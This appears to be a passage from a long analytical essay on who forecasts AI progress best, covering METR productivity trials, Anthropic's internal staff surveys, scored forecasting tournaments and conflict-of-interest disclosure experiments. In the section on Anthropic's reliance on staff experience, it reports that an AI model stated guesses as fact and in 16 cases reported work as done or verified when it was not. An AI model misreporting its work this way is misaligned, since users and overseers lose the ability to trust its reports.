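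In two cases, the people with the strongest views about AI were the hardest to measure. Hubert Dreyfus is missing from an expert survey because he expected so little of AI, and some developers are missing from METR's data because they expected so much of it.

Timing tasks had also become difficult, because some developers let an AI agent work on one task while they did another and then couldn't say how long either had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR thinks the raw figures probably understate the speed-up, and that developers in early 2026 were probably faster with AI than those of a year before.

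Later evidence points the same way but doesn't provide a numerical estimate. On Anthropic's own AI research tests, Mythos Preview passed every threshold representing eight hours of skilled human work and two of the three representing 40 hours. Models like this can do far more than the ones in METR's first trial, so the 19% slowdown found there can't be assumed to hold for current tools. But Anthropic's tests are graded automatically, and METR's first trial gave reason to doubt that such tests are a good guide to everyday work. METR has proposed several replacements for its study design, including shorter experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers can't choose.

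### The certainty trough

If using a tool can mislead people, those who build it may be less easily misled. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) examines how close knowledge of a technology affects confidence in it. MacKenzie, a sociologist who had studied nuclear missile guidance systems, thought the pattern was more complicated than a steady rise from fear among those who know nothing about a technology to trust among those closest to it.

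The makers of a technology are fairly uncertain about it, because they know about the awkward test results and the assumptions behind the official figures. People who rely on the technology or promote it, but don't make it, are the most certain. Opponents and people committed to a rival technology are also uncertain. If uncertainty is plotted against distance from the technology, the curve dips in the middle, and this dip is the trough. It adds a third group to the idea that "distance lends enchantment", which O'Donovan and colleagues applied to AI researchers.

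An important objection comes from Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers and found that the makers of a model were sometimes worse than its users at spotting its flaws. It was also hard to say who counted as a maker, since people in many places built parts of the models and used parts that others had built. This problem is extreme in AI. Anthropic's engineers are both makers and heavy users, because they use Claude to build the next Claude.

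METR's first trial partly fits the trough. The developers who would do the work expected to save 24% of their time, while experts who only read a description of it expected savings of 38% or 39%. But the machine learning experts were closer to AI than the developers were, though they didn't know the code. A graph with a single measure of distance can't represent someone who is close to the model but far from the job.

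A study led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers found that people generally overestimate how accurate language models' answers are and have trouble telling correct answers from incorrect ones (UC Irvine, 2025). This fits the middle of the trough, though it doesn't show that makers do better than ordinary users.

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, November 2026) compares the answers of 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI with those of 212 members of the public. Most people in both groups doubted that AI can be creative, but 74% of the public strongly doubted it, compared with 32% of the practitioners. The public, who are further from AI, were more certain that it lacks this ability, so in MacKenzie's terms they resemble the opponents more than the believers.

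That comparison can't confirm or refute the trough, because showing a dip in the middle takes at least three groups. Whether AI is "creative" also depends on what the word means. And the groups differ in more than distance, since Loakman and Lin collected the answers in 2025 through university email lists, industry contacts, Reddit and a site where people exchange surveys. They point out that practitioners have a conflict of interest on another question, whether companies should be allowed to train models on public data without the copyright holders' consent. Practitioners were much more willing to allow this (31% against 4%), and their careers may benefit from it.

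People who know less about AI can be more eager to use it without thinking more highly of it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) combined data from several countries with a series of studies. People who scored lower on knowledge of AI were typically more open to using it, and their beliefs about how capable or ethical AI is didn't explain this. They were more likely to find AI magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to need human qualities.

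A person's enthusiasm for a product is a poor guide to how capable they think AI is, and an even worse guide to their timeline. Someone who finds a chatbot magical may have no view on when AI will match people across all work. Another person may become less impressed after learning how the chatbot works, without moving their forecast later.

The trough fits timeline forecasts badly. Company leaders, who are among the closest to the technology, give the earliest dates, and the experts on forecasting panels give later ones. Developers look more uncertain only when they judge the models they already have. Anthropic's staff, for example, expect enormous progress by 2030 but write long lists of their current model's mistakes.

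### When companies ask their own staff

Anthropic uses such judgements as formal evidence. It had to decide whether its models could replace its own researchers, which would trigger stricter requirements under its safety policy. Automated tests had stopped helping because recent models passed nearly all of them, so it asked its employees. It has done this since at least 2025, when the system card for Claude Opus 4 included an "internal model use survey".

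Two surveys from 2026 asked whether a model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, or could do so after three months of work on the tools around it.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who answered | 16 | 18 |
| First answers | 5 chose something other than "unlikely within three months" | 1 said it already could; 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months |
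| Follow-up | With those 5 only | None |
| Final result | 15 put the chance below 50%; 1 never answered directly | As above |

Anthropic originally reported that none of the participants in the Opus survey thought the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that five employees had given higher answers. Anthropic followed up with them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them had never directly said that the model fell short, and METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

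Checking only the high answers biases the results even if every conversation is fair. Suppose four of 16 employees really think the model has a good chance and 12 don't, and a quarter of each group misread the question and give the opposite answer. Six people then give high answers, three of them by mistake. After follow-up with those six, three high answers remain. The correct count is four, but nobody follows up with the fourth believer, who gave a low answer by mistake.

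METR had other complaints about the survey. The lowest answer available was "<50% chance", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% had to tick the same box as one who thought it was zero. The introduction described the survey to staff as one of the company's main ways of ruling the capability in or out, and a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, citing its 2025 trial. It accepted the conclusion that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but mainly because of evidence outside the survey.

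Even this review wasn't fully independent. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions.

Anthropic wrote that the high answers for Mythos Preview would probably have come down after clarifying conversations, as they had before, but that it hadn't held any. It called the results consistent with the model being unable to replace an entry-level researcher. Zvi objected that this was the wrong test because the results didn't rule out that the model could. The criticism is fair, since one employee in 18 said that the model already did.

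Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than having no AI, and the typical answer was around four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* works out what would follow if that were literally true. Redwood, a non-profit that studies AI safety, takes the claim to mean that AI helps as much as if every employee worked four times as fast. In that case, the post's median forecast for the Automated Coder would move from about four years away to 1.3 years away.

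Redwood thinks the real figure is closer to 1.55. Its model of the speed of AI progress, relative to having no AI help, is roughly

speed = (2/3) × L^0.55 + 1/3

where L is how much faster staff work. The power of 0.55 reflects the fact that faster staff still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. The last third is progress from larger training runs, which quicker staff don't speed up. With L = 4, progress is about 1.75 times as fast. With L = 1.55, it is less than 1.2 times as fast.

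Anthropic agreed that four times the productivity would less than double its overall pace. But it thought doubling the pace would take about ten times more uplift than it had observed, whereas Redwood's formula requires L to reach only about 5.3. Redwood complained that Anthropic had published neither the question nor what it took "productivity" to mean.

Estimates of how much AI raises productivity depend heavily on whether they count work that wouldn't have been done without it. An engineer who works 40 hours a week might spend 38 of them on ordinary work that would take 50 hours without AI. In the other two, she might use AI to make charts that would have taken 110 hours by hand, and that she wouldn't otherwise have made. The week's output would have taken 160 hours without AI, four times as long, but AI sped up the work she would have done anyway by only about 32%. *Anthropic Publishes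 Internal Research* (2025) reports that an earlier survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers found that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have been done without it. They estimated their productivity gain at 50%, up from 20% a year before.

Staff also disagree with each other. Their survey estimates of the gain from Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. In the same month, February 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei gave a much lower figure, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding models were speeding things up by perhaps 15% to 20% in total. The two figures may be compatible, because he was probably describing the whole company's progress and not individual work.

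In their first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some Anthropic employees claimed that it had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic investigated and found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Anthropic admits that it checked only the positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

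By June 2026 Anthropic was relying even more openly on experience. It wrote that the most important factor in its decision about Claude Mythos 5 was that its staff used the model extensively every day and it didn't seem close to replacing them. To support this, it searched 886 everyday uses for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. In 41 the model had stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In one case it described a revised workflow as "verified end-to-end" without running it, and the workflow failed as soon as the user tried it.

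These examples are more persuasive than a poll because readers can judge them for themselves. They show that the model makes mistakes, but not how much work it can take over despite them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next models, published in September, still rated those models "well below" the company's human researchers and engineers, and METR's outside tests were consistent with that.

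Nobody outside Anthropic could have made most of these judgements, since outsiders hadn't used the models for months of real research. But few people have a larger stake in the answers than Anthropic's employees, and the direction of that stake depends on the question. The company benefits if its models seem able to do a researcher's job when it is raising money, and if they seem to fall short when greater capability would bring heavier safety requirements. An employee might sincerely tell one survey that AI has made her four times as productive and another that it couldn't replace a new recruit, and both answers could be true and still serve the company's interests.

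### People who changed their minds

In June 2025 Patel wrote that spending over 100 hours trying to build AI tools for his podcast, for jobs such as editing transcripts, had made him expect transformative AI later. The models did each job passably, but they didn't learn from his corrections as a human assistant would over several months. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn on the job as well as people do. In December 2025 he was still pessimistic about the short term for much the same reason, though very optimistic about the long term.

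Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, changed his view of coding agents within months. In October 2025 he said that the industry was exaggerating what they could do and that AGI was about a decade away. He had just written a small chatbot from scratch and found the agents little help with such unusual code. In January 2026 he said that he had still written most of his code by hand in November, but that agents were writing about 80% of it by December.

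Karpathy's January post was about programming and didn't give a new date for AGI. So it is firm evidence that using AI raised his estimate of its capabilities, but weaker evidence that it shortened his timeline. Someone can hand most of their coding to AI and still think other abilities are ten years away. Patel's complaint that models don't learn on the job would still apply however good their code became.

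The two men were also judging different work with different models. Karpathy's change came after new models arrived in late 2025, so it reflects progress in AI as well as his own experience. Published cases like these are not a representative sample, because people who try a new model and keep the same forecast seldom write about it.

Hands-on experience doesn't move estimates in one fixed direction, and for a well-informed forecaster it shouldn't. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035 and is about to spend a month using a new model. She thinks the model is equally likely to impress or disappoint her. If being impressed would raise her estimate to 50%, being disappointed must lower it to 30%. If she expected her estimate to be above 40% on average after the month, she should raise it now.

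If most people who try the newest models change their forecasts in the same direction, then either their earlier forecasts were poor or the experience is misleading, and both are plausible. Many people last tried AI when it was much worse, and they would be right to expect more of it after a week with a current model. But the developers in METR's study thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, which would have pushed their timelines in the wrong direction.

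## Which groups have forecast AI progress best?

Comparing forecasts with what happened is the most direct way to find out whether a group predicts early dates because it knows more or only because it has a stake in AI. If company leaders predict early dates only because doing so benefits them, events should consistently happen later than they predicted. If they know something other people don't, their forecasts should be more accurate than other people's, with some dates too early and others too late.

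Since 2022, AI has mostly progressed faster than superforecasters, AI researchers and the public expected, and a little slower than company leaders predicted. This is a reason not to ignore the leaders' forecasts. But nearly all the evidence comes from a few years of fast progress, when anyone who tended to predict early dates would have done well.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The Brier score is a broader measure of accuracy:

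Brier score = average of (p − o)²

where p is the probability a forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

Suppose an optimist gives each of ten AI milestones an 80% chance of happening within a year, and a cautious forecaster gives each 30%.

| Milestones reached | Optimist's score | Cautious forecaster's score |
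|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

When someone gives every milestone the same probability p, and a share f of them happen, the score is

(p − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first part is the penalty for bad calibration. The second part is 0.21 in both rows of the table, and no choice of p can reduce it. To score below 0.21, a forecaster has to give higher probabilities to the milestones that will happen than to the others. Someone who gave 80% to the seven that happen and 20% to the other three would score 0.04.

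A stake in AI can lead a forecaster to raise all her probabilities, which improves her score in a year when AI progresses quickly. But it doesn't help her predict which milestones AI will reach. A good test of knowledge therefore needs questions with varied outcomes, but most of the AI questions scored so far have had the same outcome.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and tried to change each other's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by the time it was written. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved on four tests.

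| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these were four yes-or-no questions, the Brier scores would be about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, both far worse than answering 50% every time. (This is a little harsh, because for the first three tests the bar is whatever score AI happened to reach.)

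The domain experts forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters did, but this may not be because they knew more. They were more optimistic about both AI and climate technology, and on the climate questions their optimism made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

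People may simply expect a lot from the field they chose to work in. That would be a selection effect, and in AI it happened to shift forecasts in the right direction.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the rule that the trend will continue.

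### A survey of enthusiasts

The next year with a good set of scored forecasts is 2025. The AI Digest, a newsletter and website, recruited 421 forecasters, mainly from its own readers and followers. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so their timelines were much closer to those of company leaders than to those of ESPAI's researchers. The table combines results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The last column covers forecasters who also gave a range they thought was 80% likely to contain the answer.

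| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
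| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

About 77% of these ranges contained the outcome, so the forecasters as a group were close to well calibrated. But they were badly overconfident about revenue, which grew almost fivefold in a year. They also expected too much progress on SWE-bench and too little on Cybench, so optimism alone doesn't explain their errors.

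Survey respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher test scores than those who expected it later. Their forecasts on the five AI tests were very slightly less accurate, by a margin that chance could easily explain. This is some of the best evidence on whether people who expect HLMI early know more, because everyone answered the same questions in a year when fast progress should have favoured the early group. It doesn't settle whether having a stake in AI affects accuracy, since Epoch AI compared people by their timelines, not their employers.

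### Todd's review

The broadest comparison so far is Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which reviews 18 months of forecasts. Many of these are answers that Todd and others gave on LEAP, which he joined in August 2025. Todd is a writer who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
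|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, more than most forecasters expected | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average expert, superforecaster or member of the public | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
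| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The METR time horizon is the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. He suggests that when a leader promised something in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

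In the most striking case, FrontierMath, the AI Digest's enthusiasts, who were newsletter readers with very short timelines, forecast better than LEAP's panel, which was chosen for its expertise and forecasting skill. In early 2025, the enthusiasts forecast a score of 40% by the end of that year and were almost exactly right. In the second half of 2025, most of LEAP's forecasters expected less than 32% by the end of 2026.

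Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether to expect the new trend or the old one, so he often picked something in between. He also misjudged how test scores grow. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives a forecast of 8% a year later, while doubling every six months gives 16%. Scores can't double forever, but on hard new tests the doubling forecast has usually been closer.

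### The mathematics nobody expected

The AI researchers in the 2024 ESPAI made the largest error in Todd's review. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a long-standing mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) says the effort used as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing.

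The researchers' forecast was less than two years old and off by 28 years. They had also put HLMI at 2042, so they seemed to expect machines to beat people at every task 12 years before solving a problem like this. This makes both dates seem less carefully considered, although they don't strictly contradict each other, because people hadn't solved the problem either.

Other groups came closer. In August and September 2025, 277 experts forecast whether AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports a median forecast of 60% by 2040, which is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year. Todd had given it 7% by the end of 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off".

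Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave a median date of December 2035 for *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), with a one-in-four chance before 2030. Their forecast was almost 20 years earlier than the researchers', even though the Metaculus question was stricter, requiring the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. But only 17 people had contributed to the forecast.

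Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the breakthrough. When he made his forecast in July 2025, Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, called it "pure fantasy".

Direct experience seems to have helped some mathematicians forecast AI progress. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a question from 1946 about points in a plane. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a mathematician who had studied the proof wrote that it deserved publication in one of the field's top journals. They also bet that progress would not level off soon, and that AI would soon solve many problems that no one could dismiss as easier than they had looked. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds more important open problems. The forecast was specific and correct, though it covered only a few months.

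### How accurate AI 2027 has been

*AI 2027* is a good test of an early forecast because it included many numbers that others could check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own forecast in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and estimated that progress in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

At that pace, the scenario's progress from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place during 2027. The 65% depends on how the predictions are combined, and averaging individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the estimate rose as more results came in, reaching 70–90% by August 2026.

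AI 2027 overestimated coding benchmark scores and how quickly OpenAI's valuation would rise, but underestimated revenue growth. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It predicted that OpenAI would be valued at $500 billion in June 2025, which took until October. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, whereas Todd puts Anthropic's figure at around $65 billion.

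In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in November that one part of the scenario had been too slow. Working from METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, they calculated that AI's own contribution was making progress 1.7 times as fast. The scenario had not reached that speed-up until five months later. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even under their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's.

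If METR is right, this came earlier than people known for predicting early dates expected. But METR's wide margin of error and Anthropic's redactions mean the result isn't settled yet. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to say exactly how much, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

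### Dates the leaders missed

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks well-known public predictions, seems to conflict with Todd's fairly favorable assessment of company leaders. By September 2026, it had settled five of the 11 forecasts it tracked and marked four of those as missed.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI will outperform radiologists within five years | Missed |
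| Dario Amodei, 2025 | AI will write 90% of code by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI will be smarter than any person by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, 2025 | AI agents will join the workforce in 2025 | Missed |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a bet | AI will win Olympiad gold by 2025 | Correct |

The one successful forecast came from Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the companies, in his bet against Paul Christiano. All four failed forecasts came from people with a job or a company in AI, and all four gave dates that were too early. This is the pattern one would expect if the forecasters were biased by a stake in AI.

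In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) found that the 90% forecast had not come true by September. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). How far off Amodei was depends on whose code he meant. If he meant Anthropic's, he was a few months late with the 90% and on time with the rest. If he meant all code worldwide, as most listeners probably assumed, he was further off and had generalised too far from his own company.

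Hinton's forecast has a similar problem. The Ledger marked it as missed because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows he was wrong to say hospitals should stop training radiologists. But his prediction was about how well AI could do their work, and headcount measures demand for them.

Musk's forecast is harder to defend, but it could still hold up under Todd's rule, which allows something promised in six months to take up to 18, or three times as long. Musk was speaking a year ahead, so the rule would give him until the end of 2027. The rule is useful for planning, but it is so generous that a leader's forecast is very hard to count as wrong.

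It is also unclear whether the rule works for longer forecasts. If work takes three times as long as promised, a six-month promise is met a year late, and a ten-year promise is met 20 years late.

### Where caution paid off

Forecasters who expected little change did well on questions about the wider economy. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The AI Digest's forecasters expected three times as much public concern about technology as there turned out to be.

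An analysis that Open Philanthropy published in 2023 found a similar split among Metaculus forecasters. In a tournament with cash prizes, they underestimated AI's test scores but overestimated growth in computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

Revenue is the big exception, an economic measure that almost everyone underestimated. Still, $100 billion a year is small next to an American economy of around $30 trillion, so AI companies can earn far more than expected without visibly affecting GDP.

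It is too early to judge company staff's forecasts about the economy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of economists and AI specialists, the specialists expected larger gains in productivity and growth from AI than the other groups did. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* attributes this partly to people promoting their own investments. Those forecasts run to 2030. If growth stays ordinary until then, the people who forecast test scores most accurately may prove least accurate on the economy.

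### Few questions and one fast period

This record is much weaker evidence than it seems for ranking company leaders first and superforecasters last. Most of the questions depend on how fast language models improve, so a forecaster who gets that wrong will miss nearly all of them.

If there are n questions and the average correlation between forecasters' errors on them is ρ, they carry about as much information as

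n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With ρ at 0.6, which is a guess, four questions are worth 1.4 and ten are worth about 1.6. A hundred wouldn't be worth even two. Adding another benchmark barely helps, whereas a question about hospital hiring might.

The period matters just as much. A group's average error in any few years has two parts, its usual lean and the surprise of that period:

average error = lean + surprise

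The same forecast errors can be consistent with different biases. Suppose leaders predict milestones half a year too early, and AI researchers predict them two years too late. If AI progressed about as fast as the evidence justified expecting, these errors reflect each group's bias. But if luck brought the milestones two years sooner than the evidence justified, the researchers were unbiased and the leaders' forecasts were biased two and a half years early.

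Only forecasts from other periods can separate good judgment from a habit of predicting early dates. The pre-1980 predictions of human-level AI in AI Impacts' collection all failed, as did Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiology. Those forecasters weren't today's company leaders, but their record shows how habitually predicting early dates leads to errors when progress is slow.

The timing of Todd's review also favours his conclusion. Several of the forecasts he scored in October 2026 were for the end of that year. By October, events could already have shown that a forecast was too slow, as they did with FrontierMath, but not that one was too fast. Todd admits that his own median forecast for AI revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may prove too high. Leaders' promises tend to have such short deadlines that their misses come to light quickly, which counts against them in the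 same comparison.

Todd also scored himself, and some of his 2025 numbers weren't formal forecasts. He is open about his mistakes, and in both of his clear misses on LEAP he predicted much slower progress than occurred. But the finding that nearly everyone underestimated AI is convenient for him, because he had argued that AGI might come by 2030.

Another problem with public predictions is that people remember the extreme ones. The Ledger deliberately collects the boldest claims, so an executive who made ten sensible forecasts and one wild one will probably appear there only for the wild one. People remember Schmidt's forecast because it came true, and few will look for other executives' failed predictions about mathematics.

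The annual State of AI Report avoids this problem because it has graded all 69 of the predictions it made between 2018 and 2025. Of these, 33 were correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong. But we can't judge the forecasters' skill from this 48% success rate, because they gave no probabilities. The rate would be poor for safe predictions and excellent for predictions of unlikely events.

### From test scores to AGI

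Even a group that was clearly best at forecasting test scores might not be best at forecasting AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree less about how fast scores will rise than about what the scores mean. Even if AI reached 100% on every current test next year, Erdil could still argue that the tests left out most of what makes people useful at work.

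In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions showed no connection to how worried they were about long-term risks, including the risk from AI. If short-term skill carried over to long-term questions, one might expect the best forecasters to agree with each other about these risks more than they did.

Still, being wrong about tests has probably led some forecasters to change their minds about AGI. In 2022 the tournament's superforecasters gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* They gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the domain experts gave 9%. In spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters put AGI at 2047. The definitions and the people differ, but one would hope to see good forecasters move to earlier dates after underestimating the pace of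 progress.

### When someone with a stake turns out to be right

Suppose an outsider thinks a company leader is equally likely to be a promoter, who always says the next milestone is coming soon, or an informed forecaster, who is right 80% of the time whether or not it is. The outsider can revise those odds as each forecast turns out right or wrong.

| The leader said | What happened | Chance that she is a promoter |
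|---|---|---|
| Soon | It came soon | 56% |
| Soon | It didn't come soon | 83% |
| Not soon | It didn't come soon | 0% |

When a company leader correctly forecasts that a milestone will come soon, that slightly raises the chance that she is a promoter, because promoters forecast that every milestone will come soon and so never miss one that does. A correct forecast that a milestone will not come soon would be far better evidence of knowledge, but company leaders make few such forecasts in public.

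The correct forecast shows that ignoring her would have been a mistake. Over the past two years, someone who automatically added ten years to every date from an AI company would have been less accurate than someone who took the dates at face value.

A stake can even make a forecast more accurate by cancelling another error. Suppose a milestone will arrive in 2030, but everyone who looks at the evidence tends to forecast it five years too late. Academics forecast 2035. A company founder with the same evidence would also forecast 2035, but owning shares biases her forecast five years earlier, so she correctly says 2030. If she and the academics then correct the error they shared, but she keeps her shares, the academics will be right and her next forecast will be five years too early.

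## How panels control for interests and selection

Organisers of expert panels must decide how to handle conflicts of interest before anyone knows whose forecasts will be right. They can control who takes part, give participants reasons to answer honestly, or adjust the answers afterwards. The people with the largest stakes often have the best access to new models, so methods that reduce the influence of those stakes tend to lose some of their knowledge.

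### Disclosure

The most common control, disclosure, also takes the least effort. Experts list their employers, shares and grants, and readers adjust for possible bias. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest include disclosure. In principle, it can deal with sincere bias as well as dishonesty, because readers can correct a forecast without knowing whether the expert believes it. But they can't tell from a list of shareholdings how large the bias is, or even its direction.

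Disclosure can also make the advice worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which students guessed the value of jars of coins. Guessers saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and received a written suggestion from an adviser who had examined it closely. Guessers always earned more for being accurate. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, but others earned more when it was too high, and only some of this second group had to disclose their incentive. The table gives average results for 147 students from Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

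| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers who disclosed their conflict exaggerated about twice as much as those who kept it quiet. The guessers did discount the disclosed advice more, but not by enough to make up for this. The jars were worth $18.16 on average, so the guesses after disclosure were almost exactly right overall. But they were so scattered that the typical error was larger than without disclosure. (The drop in guessers' pay is on the borderline of what chance could produce.)

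Advisers who expect people to discount their advice may exaggerate it to compensate, and they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines both of these likely reasons for the exaggeration.

A second experiment in the dissertation involved 261 people and asked about the sale prices of four real houses. Each pair worked together for four rounds, so advisers had a reputation to protect, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed one $255,000.

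Not every experiment has found this. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Such experiments are a poor model of an engineer who sincerely believes her forecast. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who cared about their reputations, and suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Reputation probably restrains AI forecasters less, because it takes so long to learn whether an AGI forecast was right.

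Results from disclosure experiments with coin jars may not apply to forecasts of AI timelines. Disclosure is more useful for ties that readers wouldn't guess, such as a colleague's job at a firm that invested in Anthropic, than for well-known ones, such as Sam Altman running an AI company. Requiring disclosure may also lead some experts to sell their shares before joining a panel, if having nothing to declare makes them more persuasive.

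### Who can serve on official panels

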